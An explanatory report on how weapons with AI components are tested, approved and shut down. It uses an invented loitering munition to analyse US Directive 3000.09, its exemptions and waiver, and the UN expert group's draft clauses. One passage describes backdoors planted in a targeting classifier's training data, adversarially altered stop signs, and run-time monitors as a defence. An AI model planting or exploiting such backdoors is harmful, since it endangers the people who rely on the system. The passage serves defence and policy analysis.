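# Making Weapons with AI Components Safe Enough to Field: Testing, Readiness Criteria and Emergency Shutdown

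## Weapons with AI components, how they fail, and the measures against failure

A weapon with an AI component uses software trained on data, rather than written rule by rule, to do part of the work of finding, recognising or striking a target. A typical example is an attack drone whose onboard computer picks out tanks in video. Armed forces have used automatic weapons for decades, but the trained software is newer and can fail in ways that older test methods did not have to cover. To keep failures rare and their effects small, armed forces and manufacturers analyse hazards during design, test the weapon on ranges and with ordinary troops, set conditions it must meet before it moves to the next stage, train operators, and build in ways to stop it after launch. It is harder to establish how well these measures work than which of them are required.

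Much of the vocabulary comes from one American policy document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no reissued version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

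### One engagement, step by step

The Plover is an invented example of a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A crew of two launches it from a tube. It can fly for 40 minutes, carries a daylight camera and a 3 kg warhead, and sends video to the operator's tablet over a radio link. Before launch the crew enters a 4 km by 4 km search box and a 30-minute time limit. An onboard image classifier sorts what the camera picks up into "tank", "other armoured vehicle", "civilian vehicle" and "unknown", with a score between 0 and 1. The manufacturer trained the classifier on 60,000 labelled pictures, all from May to October. The Plover's operating envelope (the stated conditions in which it should work) is daylight, dry weather, open farmland and visibility above 3 km.

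The engagement begins when the camera *senses* the scene. A learned component, meaning any part whose behaviour comes from training data, may already be used in this step to sharpen the image or mark patches that could be vehicles. In the *classify* step, the network gives each patch a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.94". In the *select* step, the system picks one object as the target. The Plover uses an ordinary written rule to pick the highest-scoring tank above 0.90 inside the box, but a designer could use a learned ranking instead.

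Then somebody has to *authorise* the use of force. The operator may approve each target on the tablet, or a commander may approve the whole attack in advance by sending the Plover into the box. US policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", allows both. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but doesn't have to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon may operate autonomously. Even where the operator approves every target, the learned component influences the decision, because the operator sees a picture already labelled "tank".

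To *engage*, the Plover dives, and a tracker (often another learned component) keeps the target in the middle of the picture. A dive from 900 m at 60 m/s lasts 15 seconds. The operator can *abort* until impact, but video delay and human reaction may use up five or six of those seconds, and jamming can keep the operator from using the rest. A few automatic rules also abort the dive if the aircraft leaves the box, time runs out, the tracker loses the target or the link drops. The designers deliberately wrote these rules as plain code. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end it or get further input from the operator. After an abort, the Plover enters its fail-safe state, the condition its designers chose for faults and lost contact. It climbs away, disarms the warhead and comes down at a preset point.

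### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that lets the operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has failed.

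The Plover can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, with the same airframe and classifier in both modes. In confirm mode it is semi-autonomous because it waits for the operator to approve a target. In search mode it is autonomous because it attacks the first tank that satisfies its rule. The operator watches, ready to press an abort key, but the weapon is operator-supervised only if the key can stop the attack in time.

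Real weapons come close to this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company markets them as having a supervising operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. All of this comes from the company's own statements. If they are accurate, the category depends on the setting and the crew's orders rather than the hardware.

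The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is less clear. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to find its members. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be. The directive does exclude general classes of targets and particular models of tank, so a Plover with orders to attack any tank in the box is autonomous. But suppose the crew launches it at a formation that a scout saw 20 minutes ago, and the tanks have since scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the Plover may hunt for them one by one.

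A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and attack enemy radars, and it arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon even though it has no image classifier. A Plover in confirm mode has a learned component but is not autonomous. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the 2023 directive distinguishes autonomy from AI, which the 2012 version did not. It also notes that the directive bans no type of weapon and only sets out which ones need an extra senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. That does not mean the United States has such a weapon with AI making the decisions. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, a Pentagon official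 denies that the department's AI selects or strikes targets by itself, but the revised targeting doctrine described in the story discusses future systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it.

### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines failure broadly, as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, poor communications, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals), decoys, and unforeseen battlefield situations. If an enemy lures a Plover to an inflatable tank, that counts as a failure even if every part of the Plover met its specification. A manufacturer therefore cannot rule out failure in this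 sense by proving that the parts are sound.

The most serious failure is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures do not lead to an unintended engagement. For example, a Plover that circles over a tank for half an hour and reports nothing has failed without hurting anyone, whereas a Plover that dives on a tractor has caused an unintended engagement. An unintended engagement can also happen when the weapon works perfectly, for instance if its crew typed in the wrong grid square.

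The directive also explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not getting the risk as low as possible. If the Plover's makers raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99, fewer tractors will pass it, but fewer tanks will too. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and leaves the Pentagon's research and engineering office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

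### Why a learned component is harder to assure

Conventional software can be badly wrong, but engineers can usually state what it should do. The Plover's box rule, for example, is to abort if the position is outside the box. A tester can try positions inside, outside and on the boundary, feed in a false position, and compare each result with the written requirement. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognizing a tank, which may be under a net, behind a barn, burnt out, or seen from directly above at dusk. Engineers can only collect examples and use them in place of a specification. The directive partly reflects this difficulty. It calls for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, it directs officials to work out testable requirements for ethical principles such as reliability and traceability, which is much harder. It also requires tests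 that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", which someone still has to write.

A network can give a wrong answer with a high score when it meets conditions missing from its training examples. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies study of testing for the US Air Force, states that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather, and that models cannot robustly detect that an input is unlike their training data. The Plover's training pictures stop in October. In January it may score a snow-covered tractor "tank, 0.93", and the operator cannot tell from that score that the training set contained no snow. Inputs can also change slowly, through dirt on a lens or an update to the sensor's software, and the change is then easy to miss. Someone can also change them deliberately, as researchers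 did when they altered stop signs so that a classifier took them for speed-limit signs.

A small rise in the rate at which the Plover's classifier mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks can have a large effect. Suppose, again with rough, invented numbers, that the box holds 6 tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, and that in summer the classifier passes 90% of the tanks and wrongly passes 1% of the civilian vehicles. On average, 5.4 tanks and 3 civilian vehicles pass the threshold, so more than a third of the "tanks" are civilian. If snow raises the false rate to 3% and changes nothing else, 9 civilian vehicles pass, which is more than the number of tanks that do. The share of all vehicles classified correctly falls only from about 99% to 97%.

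An enemy with access to the training data can do worse by planting a backdoor, which makes the network mislabel anything that carries a certain mark but otherwise behave normally. The committee considers testing against every possible trigger intractable. It prefers to make such attacks hard to carry out and to add a monitor that checks the AI during operation. Testers can then cause a failure deliberately to see whether the monitor catches it. Engineers call this setup run-time assurance when the monitor can also hand control to a simpler, trusted controller.

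When a programmer corrects the box rule, other engineers can trace which parts of the program the correction affects. To fix the snow problem, the Plover's makers add winter pictures and train the network again, which adjusts the same numbers that produce all of its answers. The new version may be better on snow and worse on hay trailers in July. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), therefore calls for developers to evaluate a retrained model under the old conditions as well as the new ones. The directive requires tests after a change to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, and tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the algorithms rapidly on new data. These two aims are in tension. Quick retraining is a safety measure because it shortens the life of a known fault, but each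 retraining also means that some of the evidence from earlier tests no longer applies.

The same National Academies committee thinks that ordinary cyber weaknesses, the kind any networked system has, often outweigh the new ones that come with AI, so the neural network is not necessarily the part most likely to go wrong.

### The life cycle and its measures

| Stage | What happens to the Plover | Measures that act there |
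|---|---|---|
| Concept | The army states what it needs and in which conditions | Operating envelope, first list of hazards, early legal review |
| Design | Engineers build the aircraft, classifier and abort rules | Hazard analysis, fault tolerance (one fault must not be enough to cause harm), fail-safe states, run-time assurance |
| Developmental test | Engineers look for faults and check the technical requirements | Verification (does it meet the specification?), tests on unused images, mock attacks |
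| Operational test | Typical crews use it in realistic conditions | Validation (does it do what users need?), trials with jamming and decoys |
| Fielding | Units receive it for real operations | Operator training, monitoring, emergency termination (ending an attack after activation) |
| Update | Developers retrain the classifier or change its task | Retesting, a return to the old version if the new one misbehaves |
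| Retirement | The army withdraws it | Withdrawal conditions, control of leftover hardware, software and data |

Before a weapon moves to the next stage, its developers must show that certain conditions, called readiness criteria, are met. Some programmes also prepare an assurance case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the weapon is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

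The table runs in one direction, as the Air Force's traditional process did. In that process, a system that failed developmental test went back to the designers, and one that failed operational test went back to developmental test, but testing ended no later than when the service declared the system fully operational. The National Academies committee says these processes fail for AI because a model in the field is certain to meet conditions that were not in its training data. Testing therefore has to continue after fielding, in a loop of recording, retraining and retesting. This is expert judgment from 2023, not an experimental result, but it very likely applies to a weapon like the Plover. The loop depends on data sent back from the field, and units near the front often lack the bandwidth to send it. The committee also found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process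 for testing and sustaining AI.

The Pentagon has a checklist for the later stages, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). It tells developers to watch for data drift and for operators losing their skills, to prepare procedures for switching off or rolling back a system that misbehaves, to set in advance the conditions for retiring it, and to log near misses.

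### Required, carried out, shown to work

A measure's presence on a checklist shows only that somebody thought it worth listing. Suppose the army's contract for the Plover requires it to break off its dive if the link drops. The measure is then required, and it has been carried out once the engineers have written the rule, loaded it and run it. To show that it works, somebody has to jam the link during real dives and count how often the Plover breaks off. The result holds only for that sort of jamming in those conditions, and how much confidence a given number of successes justifies is a question of test statistics. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes holding up outside the intended ones. Forty successful aborts in June would therefore be evidence of the Plover's reliability, but little evidence of its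 robustness.

The gap between the first two can be wide in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review that the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, published on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, about six tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for the group that helps manage education on the guidelines, but only three were filled by February.

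The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons. The tenets are also less binding than the directive. Alissa Czyz, the review's director, described them as something the department has signalled people should implement, not an instruction. Still, monitoring after deployment is the most important measure against classifier drift, and three of the ten officials could not say whether it would happen. The survey also cannot show whether monitoring, where it does happen, would detect an error like the one with the snow-covered tractor.

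## US Directive 3000.09: what must be shown before development and before fielding

An American weapon like the Plover in search mode must pass two senior reviews on top of the normal process for buying weapons, one before formal development and another before fielding. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lists what the reviewers must verify each time. The list is long and mostly sensible, but it contains no numbers, and a developer can satisfy several items by showing that someone did the required work, whatever the result.

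### Who signs, and when

Three officials must approve the weapon before development and three before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior American officer), take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group supports their decisions. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has a representative in that group, but the director's approval is not required.

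Formal development of a major programme begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. For other programmes it begins after the preliminary design review. The Plover's makers could therefore already have a flying prototype and a trained classifier before they first go to the three officials. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. The definition includes prototypes, so an army that sends forty "experimental" Plovers to the front still needs the fielding review.

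### What the reviewers must verify

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps it within set limits, or makes it stop or get operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
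| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
| Reliability in realistic conditions | Test plans exist | Tests assess it, including under enemy action |
| Rapid reprogramming | No separate item | Tests have demonstrated that it is fast enough |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Crews use adequate training, and have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions |
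| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, officials can review little more than a design and some plans. For the Plover, they would read the box rule and the 30-minute limit on paper and check that the design accounts for tractors. The directive's requirement for an area limit was new in 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the directive, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original policy in 2012, so he knows the text well but is not a neutral judge of it. The directive sets no maximum, so a 400 km box would count as bounded, just as a 4 km one would.

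Only two of the fielding criteria use the word "demonstrated", those on human judgment and on reprogramming. Testers can check the speed of reprogramming fairly directly, by giving the Plover's makers a batch of snow pictures and timing how long they take to deliver a corrected classifier. Human judgment is harder to check, because a tester can count how often crews abort a dive at a tractor in time, but somebody then has to decide whether 34 times out of 40 is an "appropriate" level of judgment. The US government left "appropriate" flexible on purpose. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 white paper in which the government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

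The reliability criterion requires tests to "assess" the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, but it does not state what result they must show. If a careful trial showed that one Plover dive in ten hit a civilian vehicle, the trial would still have assessed reliability. The three officials would presumably refuse to sign, but they would be relying on their own judgment of what is acceptable, because the directive sets no limit that the weapon would have exceeded.

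Two of the criteria for starting development, on limits of time and area and on risk to non-targets, are not listed separately among the criteria for fielding. This is probably a matter of drafting, because the directive's general policy still requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its limits. But an official who used only the fielding list would not have to see the weapon keep to its time and area limits in flight.

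Monitoring must identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way units use the weapon. This criterion bears most directly on the snow problem. Developers also need some idea of what to monitor. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The other four teams may have found none or may not have looked.

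Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions depend on training and screen design, and are easy to verify. They do not guarantee that deactivation works, for instance when a jammer blocks the signal. In that case, the directive relies on the weapon stopping automatically, a design feature that reviewers check before development.

### Weapons that need no senior review

Many weapons with AI components are exempt from review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if none of their modes is intended to work autonomously. So are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers. The remaining exemptions cover operator-supervised defensive weapons that attack only objects, not people. These may protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. They may also protect drones and uncrewed vessels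 on operations.

The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemptions. Under the old rules, Scharre explains, a supervised weapon of this kind had to be near people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Networked weapons with nobody nearby now qualify, so the Pentagon could put Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Scharre adds that the condition about fast or numerous attacks does not apply when the weapon defends uncrewed vehicles. There is a practical case for the change, since a drone boat needs protection and has no crew. But with nobody nearby, the weapon can't be shut down by hand if the network fails.

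Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. The testing rules apply whatever route the Pentagon uses to buy a weapon, and the acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, ideally before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares the documentation requirement to a new box on a form, which makes programme staff consider whether their weapon needs a review. Before 2023, they could complete the whole process without considering this.

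The Plover needs both reviews because it has a search mode. A confirm-only version would be exempt, even though it would have the same classifier and the same weakness in snow. The exemption depends on the operator's role, regardless of how well the classifier performs.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a weapon whose makers leave the search mode in the software while the army forbids its use. Just Security notes that armed forces already do this with some weapons. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon *intends* to use a weapon, so one with a disabled or forbidden search mode might still be exempt. Commanders would then need specific approval before using the search mode.

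The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive had a more concrete rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, the weapon could not select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission may matter little, because a weapon that starts selecting its own targets when it loses the link has an autonomous mode and should go to senior review. But an engineer could test the Plover against the old rule by jamming its communications, whereas now the engineer has to infer the same requirement from the definitions.

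Scharre considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the directive's most significant clarification, because it helps determine which weapons are semi-autonomous. The definition still leaves open whether a scattered tank formation counts as such a group, and the answer decides whether three senior officials must review the weapon.

### When a changed weapon has to go back

A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Scharre calls this addition to the directive "particularly consequential". An existing non-autonomous weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs both reviews, unless it is exempt.

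Suppose the officials approved the Plover for summer farmland. A winter version, with a retrained classifier and a new operating environment, would very likely need their approval again, but a June update with 500 more pictures of hay trailers probably would not. After a dozen such updates, the classifier may behave quite differently, even if each one seemed minor. The directive compares a new version with the approved one rather than the previous one, so small changes should count cumulatively. But it doesn't specify how much change counts as "substantially", and the comparison requires someone to keep the approved version and run both on the same pictures. If the armed service asks, the working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review.

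Smaller changes fall under the retest rule, which applies after a weapon's initial operational test. Testers must check that critical safety features have not degraded and look for new operating states. An operating state is what the weapon is doing at a given moment. The Plover's states might be searching, tracking, diving, aborting and safe. A table called the state transition matrix records which states can follow each state. The Plover can go from diving to aborting and from aborting to safe, but it must never go from safe back to diving.

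Suppose an update lets a Plover that has lost its target climb and look again. This adds a "reacquiring" state and transitions into and out of it. The new state needs its own tests, as specified by the director of operational testing, and the change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

This rule works well for written code, because an engineer can list the states and see what has changed. But retraining the classifier may change which vehicles the Plover dives at without changing any state or transition. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule broadly and gives machine learning as an example of a change in operating state that would send a weapon back for testing. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which is broad enough to permit that reading, though a programme office under time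 pressure might prefer a narrower one. Under a narrower reading, the general duty to test "any further changes" would still apply, but it would require only "appropriate" testing aimed at critical safety features, and the directive does not specify whether a target classifier is one.

The 2012 version required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the new software to see whether anything has broken. The 2023 version replaced this with a requirement to use the "best-available" means and methods. Scharre considers the flexibility important because the technology moves fast. That is reasonable for learned components, since the best ways to test them are still changing. But the regression test was worth keeping alongside the new wording, because repeating the old tests is the obvious way to catch what retraining has broken.

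A separate Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It would apply if a coding assistant rewrote the Plover's box rule. Human review of code is much less useful for a classifier, because nobody can find the tractor error by reading its millions of trained numbers.

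### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre describes this clause as effectively a way out of the approval process. The 2012 policy named all three reviewing officials together as those who could request a waiver. The 2023 text joins them with "or", so apparently any one of them can now request it alone.

The clause doesn't define "urgent military need", set an expiry date or require a substitute check. As worded, the waiver covers only the senior reviews and their criteria. The testing rules are in another part of the directive, so a Plover with a waiver would still need realistic tests, but no senior official would have to look at the results before fielding. The 2012 version said that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The current version omits that sentence, but the armed services have a separate duty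 to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that duty.

Congress has since added some outside control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver, and a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons is required until the end of 2029. These laws make a waiver harder to hide from Congress, but no one can tell from a notice whether the weapon is reliable.

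Neither the Congressional Research Service's primer nor Scharre's commentary reports a granted waiver or a completed review. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can therefore compare the criteria with each other and with the 2012 version, but cannot check how strictly the three officials apply them to a real weapon.

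### How safe is safe enough

The directive calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be before it is approved. Neither his commentary nor the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer gives a figure for these thresholds, though one may exist in unpublished guidance. The directive mentions them alongside new test methods in a sentence about research and development priorities, so they seem to be a research task rather than an existing standard that weapons must meet.

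One error limit would not suit all weapons, because the effect of a given error rate depends on where the weapon is used. In the earlier summer example, more than a third of the "tanks" that the Plover's classifier passed were civilian vehicles. With 30 civilian vehicles in the box instead of 300, and the same 1% error rate, the share falls to about 5%. Both cases would meet a department-wide limit of 1%. The directive instead requires a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which lets reviewers demand more of a Plover near a village than of a gun that shoots at rockets over open sea.

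That argument does not justify having no numerical limit for any weapon. The Pentagon could set a limit for each type of weapon in each stated environment before testing starts. Otherwise officials decide whether a test result is good enough after they have seen it, when the programme has already spent most of its money. They may decide well, but they will be under pressure to accept the result.

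The best-known change in the directive's wording raises the same difficulty. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated against adaptive enemies. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

The case for the softer wording is strong. No finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work, and an adaptive enemy will try tricks the testers did not anticipate. Because the directive counts a successful decoy as a failure, ensuring success would mean promising that no decoy will ever fool the weapon. Officials required to make that promise could either approve nothing or get used to signing statements they knew to be false. Scharre points out that zero failures are not expected under the revised definition of failure either.

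The objection to "sufficient" is that it means little until someone defines it. Testers can express confidence as a number, such as 90% confidence that fewer than one dive in fifty goes wrong, but the directive does not require this. The new wording is more honest than the old, but it would be more useful if the Pentagon published how much confidence it wants and in what.

Not all of the other changes weakened the directive. The 2012 version required reviewers to "ensure" that a weapon met the criteria, whereas the 2023 version requires them to "verify" it, which a person can actually do. The revision also added the area limit, the criterion on non-targets, the monitoring regime and the test of rapid reprogramming. Experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy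 in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. Both accounts understate the new criteria, which would require a developer to show considerably more before fielding.

### The overdue revision

The replacement that the White House memorandum ordered is three months overdue, and there is no public sign of it. The Pentagon has been working on related plans, and Vincent (2026) reports on one of them in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* without mentioning a new directive. The old standard is still in use. In November, Emil Michael called for "appropriate human judgment at every level" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). As under secretary for research and engineering, he is one of the officials who sign off before development.

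A revision may exist that the public has not seen. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, but the committees need not publish the notice. The Pentagon made no announcement in April 2026 when it approved a related document, a revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to fire at. Bloomberg reported the contents in June.

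We can only guess what the revision will change. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The senior reviews could count as assurance or as a barrier, depending on who rewrites the directive. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. For the Plover, this could prevent the manufacturer from sending out a retrained classifier that the army had not tested, but it could also delay an urgent correction.

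The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for AI in national security systems within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials were to submit the methods for review before publishing them, some at classified levels. If minimum thresholds ever appear, they could plausibly be in those test methods.

Another recent order, a memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones, gives some idea of the Pentagon's current priorities, though it concerns approvals other than the directive's senior reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo forbids a service to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also tells officials to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The argument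 about delay is fair, since soldiers can die waiting for a defence that already works. Interim approvals are the weak point because they rely on early tests, when there is the least evidence.

According to NDTV, which carried the Bloomberg story, the targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The doctrine does not remove any readiness criterion. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that starts an attack while a person only monitors it is autonomous, and the two reviews still apply unless it is exempt.

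The definitions could let more systems avoid the three officials' approval than the doctrine does. Just Security argues that the definitions should be tightened rather than replaced, and that AI agents which plan operations and propose targets do not fit the present categories. The directive covers only weapon systems. Suppose a planning program picks out a tank from drone video, an officer approves the target after five seconds, and a confirm-only Plover attacks it. The Plover is semi-autonomous and the planning program is arguably not a weapon system, so neither would need the three officials' approval.

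## The UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

The closest international counterpart to the Pentagon's directive, which binds only the Pentagon, is a set of clauses that diplomats in Geneva drafted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 member states and bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In November 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would ever become law. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, points out that individual great powers can use the consensus rule to block decisions. Because the rule gives every member a veto, any clause on testing or shutdown had to be acceptable to even the most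 reluctant government.

The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December 2025 version of that draft. Much of the later argument over wording took place in public and is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts with occasional misheard words. The group adopted its final elements in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

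He summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, whose transcript is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what negotiators removed from the text in the last round of bargaining. Neither quotes the adopted clauses in full.

### Which weapons count

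The December version covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record hours before adoption that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered and rejected proposals to base the definition on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

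The directive's exemption depends on intended use instead, so a Plover with a forbidden search mode still in its software might escape senior review under the directive but would count as autonomous under the UN text. The two texts treat target groups similarly. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, but he didn't say what happens if the formation scatters.

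### The clauses side by side

| Subject | Version of 18 December 2025 | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations" | Australia asked for "realistic" back; the UK wanted simulations only "when necessary" |
| Training | Guidance, training and instructions for commanders and operators | The UK asked for a specific mention of operators |
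| Bias in data | Measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | Peru preferred "to the extent feasible"; Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" |
| Over-reliance on the machine | Measures against automation bias; understandable interfaces | Ukraine again wanted "must" |
| Limits on operation | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair took the clauses on human control into informal talks |
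| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" automatic self-destruction or neutralisation | Part of the same informal talks |
| Modification | Legal review if a change significantly affects targeting | The UK proposed "material" as the test, and the chair adopted the term |
| Design and development | States must take the measures into account in both, and in use | The final version no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch |

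The December text uses the word "should" for nearly every safety measure. The section on reducing risk opens with what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to delete that phrase in its statement *Box IV* (2026) because the coalition wants the measures themselves to become legal obligations.

The December version used the stronger verb "must", but it required only that the measures be taken into account during design, development and use, which a manufacturer could do by discussing them at a meeting. The loss of "design and development" still matters, because the Plover's fail-safe state and abort rules are design decisions, and it is too late to add them when a commander is deciding whether to use the weapon. The chair's summary still describes risk measures at various stages of the life cycle,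 so the adopted text does not deal only with the battlefield.

The December version included a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like treaty language. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the draft.

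### "Realistic" simulations

By 2 September the draft's testing clause still mentioned simulations but no longer called them "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Australia asked for the word to be restored because realistic simulations give users confidence in a system and inform their judgment about using it lawfully. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

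Suppose the Plover's makers build a simulator from the same summer pictures they used to train the classifier. They could run 100,000 attacks in it without ever showing the classifier a snow-covered tractor, and still satisfy a clause that asks for testing "within simulations". With the word "realistic" in the clause, a reviewer in a country with snowy winters would at least have grounds to object.

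Britain proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", arguing that other means can sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. That is fair for a cheap munition, since testers may learn more from forty real dives on a snowy range than from a poor simulator. It is less convincing for situations that nobody can stage safely, such as a dive into a crowded street.

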